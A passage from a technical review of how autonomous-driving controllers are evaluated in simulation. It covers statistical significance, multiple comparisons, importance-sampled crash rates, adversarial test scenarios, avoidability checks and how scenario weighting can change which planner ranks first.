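| 1 | 95.83 | 95.48 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 97.12 | 96.02 | +1.10 |

MOVER is ahead in every row, by an average of 0.60 (standard error 0.25). With only three values, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from −0.47 to 1.67 and includes zero. With three pairs, a test that counts only which version won each pair cannot give a p-value below 0.25, however large the differences are, and it would take six wins out of six to get below 0.05.

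If Li and colleagues had trained each version once with unrelated seeds, two of the nine possible pairings would have put the equal-weights version ahead. A published lead of half a point from one training run per method is therefore very weak evidence. A rule-based controller has a small advantage over a learned policy here, since it doesn't vary with a training seed.

### Many comparisons in one table

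Even if two controllers are equally safe, a test produces a p-value below 0.05 in up to 5% of studies. Over *m* independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 19% for four comparisons, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. With very few collisions the chance is lower, because the test often cannot produce a p-value below 0.05.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. In the on-ramp scenario, the new planner was compared with four others, and its best result had a p-value of 0.047, which becomes 0.19 after correction. *MOVER* gives intervals for four closed-loop differences (two measures, each compared with two control versions). One interval excludes zero, for a gain of 1.7 percentage points in success rate, but Li and colleagues sensibly describe the whole closed-loop gain as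 statistically unresolved.

Tables that break results down by skill produce false patterns even when no one runs a statistical test. Suppose a planner has a true success rate of 80% on every one of Bench2Drive's 44 scenario types, with five routes each. Its chance of completing all five routes of a given type is 0.8^5, or 33%, so it will score 100% on about 14 types and complete two routes or fewer on two or three others. A reader would see clear strengths and a few glaring weaknesses in a planner that is equally good at every type.

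Choosing what to report after seeing the results is a hidden form of multiple comparison. A team that measures collisions, near misses, braking and success rate in five scenarios has 20 chances to find a favourable number for the abstract. Naming one measure in one scenario as the main result before the test avoids this, and the other 19 results can still go in the table.

### Reading a reported difference

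A reader can check most published comparisons in a few minutes:

1. Turn the percentages back into counts. If they do not match whole numbers, some runs are missing or the figures are averages over several tests.
2. Find out whether anyone tuned a controller on the test runs, or chose it for its results there. If so, its count is too favourable and no test can repair it.
3. Put an interval around each collision rate. For zero collisions, divide 3 by the number of runs.
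4. Compare two counts from equal numbers of runs as coin tosses, or use McNemar's test if the paper gives the paired results.
5. Count the distinct places behind the runs. If there are few, treat the p-value as a lower limit.
6. Look for the number of training seeds, and whether the gap between methods is larger than the spread between seeds.
7. Multiply the p-value by the number of comparisons the authors could have highlighted.
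8. Check that the controller with fewer collisions got across as often as the other one.

In the BehaviorBench results of Distelzweig and colleagues, the learned policy caused a collision in 4.0% of the 1,000 interactive scenes with Intelligent Driver Model traffic and PDM-Closed in 1.7%, or 40 scenes against 17. The 40 is an average over three training runs, so it does not depend on a single seed. If each of the 57 collisions were equally likely to come from either planner, the p-value for this split would be below 0.005. Multiplying by eight to correct for comparisons across the eight kinds of traffic leaves it below 0.04. Both planners drove the same scenes, so a paired test would probably be stronger, but it needs the number of scenes in which each planner alone caused a collision, which cannot be worked out from these rates.

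The learned policy therefore very probably causes more collisions than PDM-Closed in these scenes. But it also reached its goal far more often, so PDM-Closed may have crashed less partly because it entered the conflict area less often.

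## Dangerous traffic made on purpose, and crashes too rare to count

Drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles. Researchers would need about 118 million miles of driving from each controller to tell one with that crash rate from one that crashes 20% less often. At 30 mph, that is about 450 years of nonstop driving per controller. Liu and colleagues call this the "curse of rarity". A simulator runs faster than a road test, but most of its computing time still goes to simulating traffic in which nothing dangerous happens.

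Because crashes are rare, some researchers write hard test cases and run the controller through them. Others simulate continuous traffic, make dangerous behaviour more common than it is on real roads, and then correct the crash count for the change.

### Weighting the crashes

Statisticians call this correction importance sampling. Let *x* stand for everything the other cars do in one episode, *p*(*x*) for its probability in natural traffic and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the test. Let *C*(*x*) be 1 if the ego car crashes and 0 if it does not. The natural crash rate is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *C*(*x*) over every possible *x*, and multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged:

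crash rate = Σ *p*(*x*) × *C*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *C*(*x*)

The tester estimates the right-hand side by running episodes in the test traffic, counting each crash as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, and dividing the sum by the total number of episodes. If the test changes the traffic at several moments in an episode, a crash counts as the product of the ratios at those moments. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the same estimator and notes that it is unbiased, so over many repeated tests it averages out to the true rate. It is unbiased only if the test traffic can produce every situation that leads to a crash in natural traffic.

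Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 speeds up when the ego car starts its left turn, and the test raises this to one in 10. Each crash after this manoeuvre then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. About 1,000 of 10,000 test episodes contain the manoeuvre. If 200 of those end in a crash, the estimate is 200 × 0.001/10,000, or 2 crashes per 100,000 turns. In natural traffic, seeing 200 such crashes would take about 10 million episodes.

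Such a test measures crashes involving the manoeuvre precisely but leaves the total crash rate uncertain. An episode without the manoeuvre has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so a single crash there adds 11 per 100,000 to the estimate, over five times as much as the other 200 crashes together. Even if none of the 9,000 ordinary episodes ends in a crash, by the rule of three their crash rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,000, which is 17 times the estimate.

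The hard part is therefore choosing which behaviour to make more common, and some teams let an algorithm learn what to choose. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two such algorithms on a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a highway while simulated sensor noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Both algorithms found failures where plain random testing found none. Finding failures is easier than estimating their rate, because it does not require correct weights.

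### Test cases graded by required braking

A team at the University of Michigan used both approaches on Autoware.Universe and published the results in October 2026. Liu and colleagues first tested 14 driving skills with 783 test cases. They graded most cases by the gentlest braking or acceleration that would still prevent a collision, and set the boundaries mainly from recorded human driving. For the unprotected left turn, the boundaries in metres per second squared are:

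| Risk level | Braking needed | Acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.33 | up to 0.38 |
| Low | 0.33 to 2.37 | 0.38 to 1.96 |
| Medium | 2.37 to 4.18 | 1.96 to 2.73 |
| High | 4.18 to 7.06 | 2.73 to 2.87 |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 | over 2.87 |

The limit of 7.06 m/s² is roughly the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road. With no traffic, Autoware takes the left turn at 3.61 m/s. If it has 2 m left before the oncoming car's path, it must brake at 3.61²/(2 × 2), or 3.3 m/s², to stop in time, which is medium risk. With 1 m left it must brake at 6.5 m/s², which is high risk. With less than about 0.9 m left, it cannot stop before the path and has to get across before the oncoming car arrives.

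Liu and colleagues left out the trivial and infeasible cases and sampled the high-risk ones most densely. They repeated each case because neither Autoware nor the test system behaves identically every time. The seven collisions in the 273 left-turn runs came from five of the 91 cases, and none of those five ended in a collision in all three of its runs.

All seven collisions happened in runs that began with a time to collision (TTC) of 1.11 seconds or less. Whenever a run began with a TTC above 1.64 seconds, Autoware let the other car pass and entered at least 4.2 seconds after it. The 2.6% collision rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the 91 cases begin with a very short TTC.

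Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, including following another car, responding to a traffic light and yielding to a pedestrian on a crosswalk. It failed all four skills that involve a turn across another car's path at an intersection, with collision rates from 2.6% for its own left turn to 55.6% when another car turned left in front of it.

A single collision fails a skill, so skills with more cases are harder to pass. A car with an independent 1% chance of crashing in each run would fail a skill with 91 cases 94% of the time and one with 36 cases 66% of the time.

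Graded cases also do little to measure how well a controller avoids dangerous situations. A gap rule prevents collisions mainly by not entering the intersection, which is no longer an option in a case that begins one second before a collision. A learned policy that reacts quickly may do better in such cases but still crash more often in ordinary traffic, because it enters shorter gaps.

### A crash rate for whole trips

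For the other half of the assessment, Liu and colleagues had Autoware drive laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The route includes intersections with traffic lights, an unprotected left turn and roundabouts. The other cars made hostile manoeuvres more often than human drivers do, and importance sampling corrected the crash estimate for this. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is about a thousandth of that, at 3.00 per million miles.

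The accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the model of natural traffic behind them. Liu and colleagues built their model from recordings of human driving and compared its crashes with five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded 3.00. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's crash records. The team had no real data to check ordinary conditions such as traffic density and waiting times at lights.

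Few simulators have been checked this closely against real crashes, but the check covers only crashes between human drivers. Autoware sometimes does things that human drivers rarely do. In one lap it stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light and blocked the intersection, because its prediction software ignores traffic lights and expected a car facing a red light to drive through. The match with Michigan's crash rate does not show whether the simulated drivers respond to such a stop as real ones would. Autoware also received the exact positions of all other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes that sensor errors would have caused.

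None of this is likely to explain a thousandfold gap. With a gap that large, this test could also have been done without importance sampling, since Autoware would have crashed about 100 times in 33,000 miles of natural traffic. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles to have as many crashes.

### The human driver who scores 0.15

An aggressive enough attacker can hit any car, so a high failure rate in adversarial traffic may reflect the attacker more than the controller. HUGSIM, the simulator in which Look compared sixteen textbook planners with UniAD's, inserts extra vehicles into 81% of its scenarios, and in about a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them to collide with the ego car.

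*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replayed the recorded human drives through these scenarios. The replays scored 0.88 out of 1 without inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them. The average, weighted by the number of scenarios, is about 0.29, lower than the 0.32 that Look reported for UniAD's planner.

This does not make UniAD a better driver than a person, because the replay keeps to the recorded path and speed and never brakes for the inserted cars. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against treating the replay as a human baseline. A person would have avoided some of those collisions, but nobody has yet tested human drivers on the full set of scenarios, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.45 is poor or close to the best possible.

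The choice of attacker can also change which kind of controller looks safer. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned planners and three rule-based ones, including PDM-Closed and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), against four programs that generate hostile traffic. All other traffic replayed its recorded movements. For two of the four programs, the table shows the share of runs in which the ego car touched any vehicle or touched the attacker chosen at the start.

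| Scenes and program | Any vehicle: learned | Any vehicle: rule-based | Chosen attacker: learned | Chosen attacker: rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, CrashDojo | 57.5% | 59.0% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| nuPlan, CCDiff-DDPM | 21.5% | 35.3% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| nuScenes, CrashDojo | 32.5% | 22.3% | 20.5% | 7.3% |
| nuScenes, CCDiff-DDPM | 15.5% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 8.7% |

The rule-based planners collided with other vehicles at least as often as the learned ones on the nuPlan scenes, but less often on the nuScenes scenes. If only collisions with the chosen attacker count, the rule-based planners did better with all four programs on both sets of scenes, although some of the differences are small.

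In CrashDojo's tests on nuPlan, the rule-based planners never touched the chosen attacker in at least five in six of the runs where they had any contact. Replayed cars that cannot brake may account for many of these other contacts, as they did in AETHER's log-replay tests. The contact rates include every contact, whoever caused it.

### Checking that a crash was avoidable

A test case is useful for judging a controller only if some reasonable response would have prevented the crash. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses the simplest check, a formula that counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the 2 seconds before it, the ego car had 5 m of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, where *v* is the car's speed, so a car at 10 m/s needs 9.2 m.

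The formula does not account for reaction time. It also suits rear-end crashes better than crashes between cars whose paths cross. A car hit from the side halfway through a turn may have plenty of clear road ahead, and the crash then counts as avoidable under the formula even if braking would have left the car in the other driver's path. The paper treats the result as only weak evidence of a flaw that engineers could correct.

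A stricter check puts a model driver in the same situation. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, R157, describes how a careful and competent human driver would respond, and researchers have turned that description into several mathematical models. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generated collisions and tested whether three such models would have avoided them. Their main model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions, and the other two 79.7% and 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. The models disagree on the remaining 24%, so the result for those collisions depends on which model the tester picks.

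The 88.7% probably makes the generator look better than it is, because Xiao and colleagues trained their attacker to cause collisions that a reference driver of this kind would have avoided. Even so, the share for the best earlier generator they tested was only about half as large, so the main model driver could not have prevented roughly half of that generator's crashes. At roundabouts, the share for their own generator fell to 57.5%. They attribute the drop partly to the model drivers' reliance on braking, which resolves fewer conflicts where paths curve and cross. The same limitation probably applies at intersections, where speeding up to clear the lane is sometimes the safe response.

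Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, call a scenario avoidable if the ego car can continue its original movement until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible and still reach the end without leaving the road or causing a collision. Their program constructs an escape that meets these conditions for every scenario it accepts.

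The program plans the escape using the attacker's future movements, which no driver knows. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran a second check, in which the ego car braked in its lane after the same 0.6-second delay. This prevented a collision in all 284 valid scenarios and never required a deceleration above 2.0 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. The delay is short, however, since Liu and colleagues use 1.5 seconds as the reaction time of a surprised driver.

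All 284 scenarios involve either a cut-in or sudden braking by the car in front. When Zeng and colleagues tried to generate conflicts with turning cars, 13% of attempts produced a valid scenario on one dataset and at most 2% on the other. So far, the method rarely works at intersections, where this kind of check would help most.

*SaFeR* (2026) trains a network to recognise positions from which a collision is already unavoidable, and uses it to keep the simulated attacker out of them. The network's output is an estimate, and so is the conclusion that a crash was unavoidable when a search finds no safe manoeuvre. Finding one proves that the crash was avoidable, but as Jing and colleagues note, failing to find one does not prove that it was unavoidable.

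A comparison of two controllers on hard cases should leave out unavoidable crashes, because they don't show which controller is better. They should still count in an estimate of the crash rate on the road, since the human crash rate includes them too.

### From a simulated rate to a real road

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity a safety claim needs as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from those the car will meet in use. If a test sorts scenarios into types, this probability is the sum of each type's failure rate multiplied by its frequency. The table uses invented numbers for two controllers at an unprotected left turn.

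| Situation | Share of real turns | Controller A collides | Controller B collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light oncoming traffic | 95% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Dense oncoming traffic | 4.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Oncoming driver speeds up | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| Average with equal shares | – | 1.68% | 0.36% |
| Average with real shares | – | 0.008% | 0.022% |

On the road, A would have about a third as many collisions as B, even though a test with equal numbers of each situation makes B look almost five times safer. A's estimated collision rate also depends heavily on the 0.1%, the hardest share to measure. If oncoming drivers sped up twice as often, A's collision rate would rise by 60%.

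Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing many such faults barely changes how often the system fails. Similarly, a team that fixes dozens of failures found in adversarial traffic may make its car hardly any safer.

Even with the right shares, a controller's simulated failure rate may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated rate and a measured real one into three parts: chance error in the simulated sample, chance error in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the two chance errors but not the bias.

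In the worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, which gives 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. With 4,000 simulated runs and 102 near misses, confidence rises to 91%, which is still too low. If engineers improve the simulator and it then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, it just passes.

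Extra simulation helps little because the 500 real scenarios account for about 86% of the variance. Doubling the simulated runs lowers the standard error only from 0.88 to 0.85 points. Most of the gain in confidence came from the simulated rate happening to move closer to the real one.

After the simulator passes the check, 50,000 simulated runs in the example give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval covers only the chance error in the simulation, but the check allowed the simulated and real rates to differ by up to 2 percentage points, more than half the real rate. The 500 real scenarios alone give an interval from about 2.1% to 5.4%.

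Collisions are much harder to check than near misses. If a car makes 500 real left turns and 2,000 simulated ones without a collision, the results agree, but the real collision rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also misses them could pass. They propose adding other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models, but have not worked out how to combine it with the test results.

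Liu and colleagues ran small-scale tests on the real Mcity track. They drove a Lincoln running Autoware among virtual cars and saw crashes like those in the simulator. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving in ten graded cases, five of which had a robotic dummy car turning left across its path. The Tesla passed all ten, but a car that crashed in 20% of such cases would also pass all ten about one time in nine.

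## Results that change from one scenario to another

In the 2018 Honda study, the time-to-collision rule succeeded in 87.6% of runs, averaged over five scenarios. It almost always got the car across in four scenarios and usually timed out in the fifth. Averages like this appear in most abstracts, and they can hide that different controllers perform best in different scenarios.

### Three traffic densities and a merge

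In April 2026, Saeed Rahmani and colleagues reported that their hybrid of reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) collided 21% less often than pure MPC. Their paper, *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, compares three controllers at an intersection without signals in highway-env. Pure MPC follows a reference path and brakes to a stop when the time to collision falls below a threshold. The hybrid keeps the MPC and the braking rule, but a learned policy sets the target speed. The third controller uses only reinforcement learning, so the network also steers.

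Each controller drove 1,000 runs at each of three traffic densities. Light traffic starts with 2 other cars, moderate with 5 and dense with 10, and new cars arrive more often as density increases. The other cars do not try to avoid collisions. The same controllers then drove on a highway on-ramp without any retraining.

| Scenario | Hybrid: success | Hybrid: collisions | MPC: success | MPC: collisions | Pure learning: success | Pure learning: collisions |
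|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, light | 94.8% | 5.2% | 89.4% | 10.5% | 83.4% | 5.9% |
| Intersection, moderate | 82.6% | 17.2% | 77.6% | 22.3% | 73.8% | 26.1% |
| Intersection, dense | 67.3% | 32.2% | 62.8% | 36.4% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| Intersection, all runs | 81.6% | 18.2% | 76.6% | 23.1% | 70.2% | 24.7% |
| On-ramp, dense | 83.3% | 16.7% | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |

The 21% reduction is relative. The collision rate falls from 23.1% with pure MPC to 18.2% with the hybrid, a difference of about one run in 20. The hybrid's rate is 50% lower than pure MPC's in light traffic, 23% lower in moderate traffic and 12% lower in dense traffic, but the gap in percentage points varies much less (5.3, 5.1 and 4.2).

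In dense traffic, the hybrid's advantage in success rate is significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.039), but its advantage in collisions narrowly misses significance (p = 0.053). Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks when conflicts are frequent. The relative benefit does shrink, but the drop from 5.1 to 4.2 points could easily be due to chance, because the dense-traffic figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The team also reports that a few crashes in dense traffic are unavoidable. These crashes count equally against both controllers, which makes the relative reduction look smaller.

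Pooling results across scenarios can hide differences in safety, as the comparison between pure MPC and pure reinforcement learning shows. Over all 3,000 runs, MPC succeeded more often (p < 0.001), but the difference in collisions was not significant (p = 0.146). In light traffic, the learned policy had fewer collisions than MPC (59 versus 105, p < 0.001), while in dense traffic it had more (421 versus 364, p ≈ 0.01).

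The learned policy did better in light traffic, but it left the road or ran out of time in 10.7% of those runs, and a car is unlikely to hit anyone after it leaves the road.

On the on-ramp, the ranking of the hybrid and pure MPC reversed. With one or two other cars, both succeeded in every run. With four, pure MPC collided in 12.2% of runs and the hybrid in 16.7%, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the speeds the hybrid had learned at the intersection made it harder to find a good moment to merge. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

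Pure reinforcement learning left the road within the first few steps in all 3,000 on-ramp runs. Its input describes every car by global coordinates, so the same numbers refer to different places on a new road, whereas both MPC-based controllers receive a reference path for that road. The result therefore shows that the network could not steer on an unfamiliar road, but not whether it could have judged a gap there, because it left the road too early. The team notes that a larger training budget or more work on the reward might have improved the network's results at the intersection.

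### Training on one intersection and testing on another

Isele and colleagues ran a more systematic transfer test in 2018. They trained a time-to-go network on each of their five scenarios and tested it on the other four without further training. They trained each network for 25,000 runs instead of 250,000 to keep it from overfitting to one scenario. The table gives success rates, with the main experiment's time-to-collision rule for comparison.

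| Tested on | Trained on Right | Trained on Left | Trained on Left2 | Trained on Forward | Trained on Challenge | TTC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 99.0% | 98.5% | 81.1% | 98.1% | 74.1% | 99.6% |
| Left | 87.7% | 96.3% | 76.8% | 95.1% | 66.2% | 99.7% |
| Left2 | 70.1% | 76.3% | 91.7% | 74.5% | 74.6% | 99.4% |
| Forward | 87.2% | 97.2% | 79.0% | 97.6% | 69.9% | 99.9% |
| Challenge | 58.7% | 60.7% | 72.3% | 62.4% | 78.5% | 39.2% |

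The networks succeeded in 92.6% of runs on average in the scenario they had trained on and 78.0% in the others. Networks trained on Left and Forward did well on all three single-lane scenarios. Among the networks that had not trained on the six-lane Challenge road, the one trained on Left2, which crosses two lanes, did best there. The network trained on Challenge, the hardest scenario, had the lowest success rate of the five on every single-lane scenario.

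In each of the four easier scenarios, the rule beat every network, including the one trained on that scenario. In Challenge, every network beat the rule, even the one trained only on right turns. The comparison favours the rule, though, because the team set the rule's threshold separately for each scenario but did not adjust the networks. A fair transfer test would keep the same threshold across scenarios. The transfer results also omit collision rates, so readers cannot tell whether the networks failed by crashing or by waiting.

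Isele and colleagues thought the pattern came largely from the network's input, a grid of cells laid over the intersection. In *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) replaced the grid with a description of the ego car's path. They divided the next 50 m into one-metre patches and gave the network the times when another car will reach each patch and when the patch will be clear again. A straight crossing and a curved one look nearly the same in this form.

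They trained networks on a straight crossing with one lane in each direction, one with three lanes in each direction, or both, and tested them on 13 scenarios in SUMO, with 1,000 episodes each. The test scenarios included left turns, merges, curved roads and a Y-shaped junction. They report that the networks generalized to the unseen layouts. The network they chose to develop further had trained only on the three-lane crossing. In the 2018 study, by contrast, the network trained on the widest road transferred worst.

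Kurzer and colleagues also wrote a better rule than the one in the 2018 study. For each lane, their rule compares the other car's arrival time with the ego car's. It accelerates if the two times differ by more than 1.6 seconds in every lane and otherwise brakes. The Honda rule lacked this lane-by-lane timing. Kurzer's rule performed about as well as the best learned policy, so much of the learned policy's advantage in 2018 may have come from being compared with a weak rule.

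However, the traffic was much lighter than in Challenge. A new car entered each lane about every 10 seconds for the first half minute and every 20 seconds after that, so a controller that waited would probably get a gap. Kurzer and colleagues describe the rule as tuned, and if they tuned it on the 13 test scenarios, its results are somewhat better than it would get on new scenarios.

Newer learned planners still do much worse on unfamiliar routes. Fail2Drive, a 2026 benchmark in CARLA, pairs familiar routes with matching ones that contain unusual situations. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on supervising learned planners while they drive, lists results for 11 planners, whose success rates were all 6 to 24 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar routes. SimLingo had a higher success rate than AlignDrive on the familiar routes (79.3% to 75.7%) but a lower one on the unfamiliar routes (55.0%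 to 62.7%).

The *AutoAgent0* system puts hand-written safety checks around a learned planner and lets a language model choose a recovery manoeuvre when the checks reject every plan. With it, the planner SparseDriveV2 lost 4.7 points on the unfamiliar routes instead of 21.3. Part of that gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the team trained extra pedestrian and static-obstacle detectors for the Fail2Drive tests.

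### Ordinary turns in three simulators

Gao and colleagues studied a narrower task, an ordinary turn of about 90 degrees, and compared results across simulators. Their November 2026 benchmark, LaWanle, contains 269 recorded turns by human drivers. The turns come from three simulators that rebuild recorded drives as photorealistic scenes, with 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. The models drive each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts, such as half a metre to one side or 3 degrees off course.

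Scoring begins 20 m before the junction and ends 5 m after it. A model fails the turn if it leaves the drivable area, causes a collision, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light does not count as a failure. If the run ends for a reason unrelated to turning, such as a collision that another car caused, the turn is not counted. An asterisk in the table marks a simulator that the model's developers trained on or reported results for.

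| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4.3% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| AutoVLA | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| DrivoR | 13.2% | 37.8% | 54.3%* |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1%* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0%* | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| garage | 54.2%* | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Gao and colleagues' own policy | 75.9%* | 56.4% | 46.6% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The five models with a home simulator passed an average of 64% of the turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two. Among the six models from other teams, a different one came first in each simulator. WA-JEPA passed the most turns on HUGSIM and the second fewest on AlpaSim. Its developers had not trained it on HUGSIM scenes, but they may have chosen the final version based on its HUGSIM score.

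UniAD has no home simulator among the three, yet it passed 57% of the turns on HUGSIM and less than 10% on the others, so home advantage does not explain all of the variation. The simulators also differ in their cameras, their route instructions and the software that converts a planned path into steering. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's steering software with software like AlpaSim's, their own policy passed only half as many turns. A success rate in one of these simulators therefore depends on the simulator's steering software as well as the driving model.

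The differences between models are also less certain than they look in the table. The 99 HUGSIM turns are at only 22 places, and just 4 of the 21 pairs of models differ clearly on these turns.

Few of the failures involved traffic. For the six models from other teams, leaving the road accounted for 38% to 48% of the failed turns, depending on the simulator, and at-fault collisions with other vehicles for about a tenth. Small steering errors were enough to cause some of the failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction made three of the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns that they otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting the direction of each plan fixed 36 of 71 failed turns.

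These failures cannot occur in the 2018 study, where the ego car's path is fixed and the controller mainly decides when to go. A policy that steers from camera images can choose a safe gap and still hit the kerb, so its success rate at an intersection depends on both its steering and its judgement of traffic. LaWanle includes no rule-based planner, so it cannot show whether learned or rule-based controllers turn better.

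### Twenty-eight kinds of event

Bao, Ruan and colleagues published the NavSafe-∞ benchmark in September 2026. According to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), it contains 280 photorealistic scenarios that its developers built from recorded drives around 28 kinds of safety-relevant events. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of the scenarios and a rule-based planner in 81%.

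A gap of 19 points over 280 scenarios is far too large to be due to chance. Picking the best of 20 policies on the test itself also biases the comparison toward the learned policies. However, a rule-based planner needs a list of nearby road users. If the simulator supplied their exact positions, as nuPlan does for PDM-Closed, part of the gap comes from perception, because the learned policies had to find the other cars in camera images.

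Results for other learned planners on NavSafe-∞ are mostly well below 62%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* reports 29.4% for ReCogDrive-IL, and 31.1% after adding a method for selecting better plans. *AutoAgent0* reports between 21.0% and 50.7% for eight planners, and divides the events into four groups: TC, VRUC, TV and TI (traffic incidents). The published percentages are consistent with groups of 100, 40, 110 and 30 scenarios, with each scenario run three times. The table shows the three planners with the highest overall success rates and the best planner in the TI group.

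| Planner | All 280 | TC (100) | VRUC (40) | TV (110) | TI (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 50.7% | **58.7%** | 31.7% | 52.4% | 43.3% |
| GTRS-Dense | 49.5% | 52.0% | 40.0% | **54.2%** | 36.7% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 48.8% | 54.0% | **43.3%** | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| MTDrive-SFT | 31.8% | 30.3% | 15.0% | 35.8% | **44.4%** |

A different policy leads in each scenario group. MTDrive-SFT leads on traffic incidents, although its overall success rate is 19 points below DrivoR's. It leads by one run out of 90, which may well be luck. SparseDriveV2 has a larger lead over DrivoR in the VRUC group, with 52 successes to 38 in 120 runs.

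Adding the *AutoAgent0* checks and recovery manoeuvres raised SparseDriveV2's overall success rate to 63.6%, still about 17 points below the rule-based planner. The largest improvement was on traffic incidents, where the paper's examples show the car yielding and then completing a turn. But the car drove less smoothly, and its comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

### How the weights choose the winner

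An overall success rate weights each scenario by its share of the test. A controller that leads in every scenario also leads overall under any set of weights, but if each controller leads in some scenarios, the overall leader depends on the weights.

The 2018 transfer results allow a small example comparing the time-to-collision rule with the network trained on Left. In this example, Challenge can make up any share of the test, and the four easier scenarios split the rest equally.

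| Share of Challenge in the test | TTC rule | Network trained on Left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.6% | 90.5% |
| 20% (all five equal) | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| 26% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 79.5% |

Neither controller's driving changes from row to row. The rule-based controller scores about 2 points higher than the network when the scenarios are weighted equally, but adding a second scenario as hard as Challenge would probably put the network ahead.

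The mix of scenarios also affects how Rahmani and colleagues' hybrid compares with pure MPC. In dense traffic, the hybrid's collision rate was 4.2 percentage points lower than pure MPC's at the intersection but 4.5 points higher on the on-ramp, so it is the safer of the two only if intersections make up more than about 52% of such situations. At the intersection, the hybrid collided less often at all three densities, so the mix of densities affects only the size of its advantage. If 90% of the runs were in light traffic, 8% in moderate and 2% in dense, the collision rate would be 12.0% for pure MPC and 6.7% for the hybrid, a reduction of 44% instead of the 21% reported in the abstract.

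The number of scenarios of each kind in a benchmark determines how much that kind counts toward an average over all scenarios. On NavSafe-∞, DrivoR leads SparseDriveV2 by 50.7% to 48.8% when every scenario counts equally. When each of the four scenario groups counts equally, SparseDriveV2 leads by 46.7% to 46.5%. The second lead is negligible, but a table showing only that average would reverse the ranking. Bench2Drive also reports an unweighted mean over five abilities, so an ability with few routes counts as much as one with many. *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists the five as overtaking, merging, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs.

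Weights can also leave a skill with almost no effect on the overall score. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 overall, but garage passed 51% of the LaWanle turns and WA-JEPA 68%. Gao and colleagues found that failed turns accounted for only 8% to 12% of the score lost by the models they examined. Most of the remaining loss depended on how the models reacted to inserted vehicles.

Results can vary with the mix of places even within one simulator. In HUGSIM, WA-JEPA passed 71% of its starts on the 15 places from the KITTI-360 dataset, the most of any model, but 61% on the five from Waymo, which put it sixth of seven. The Waymo ranking is very uncertain with so few places, but any average over the two datasets depends on how many scenes each supplied.

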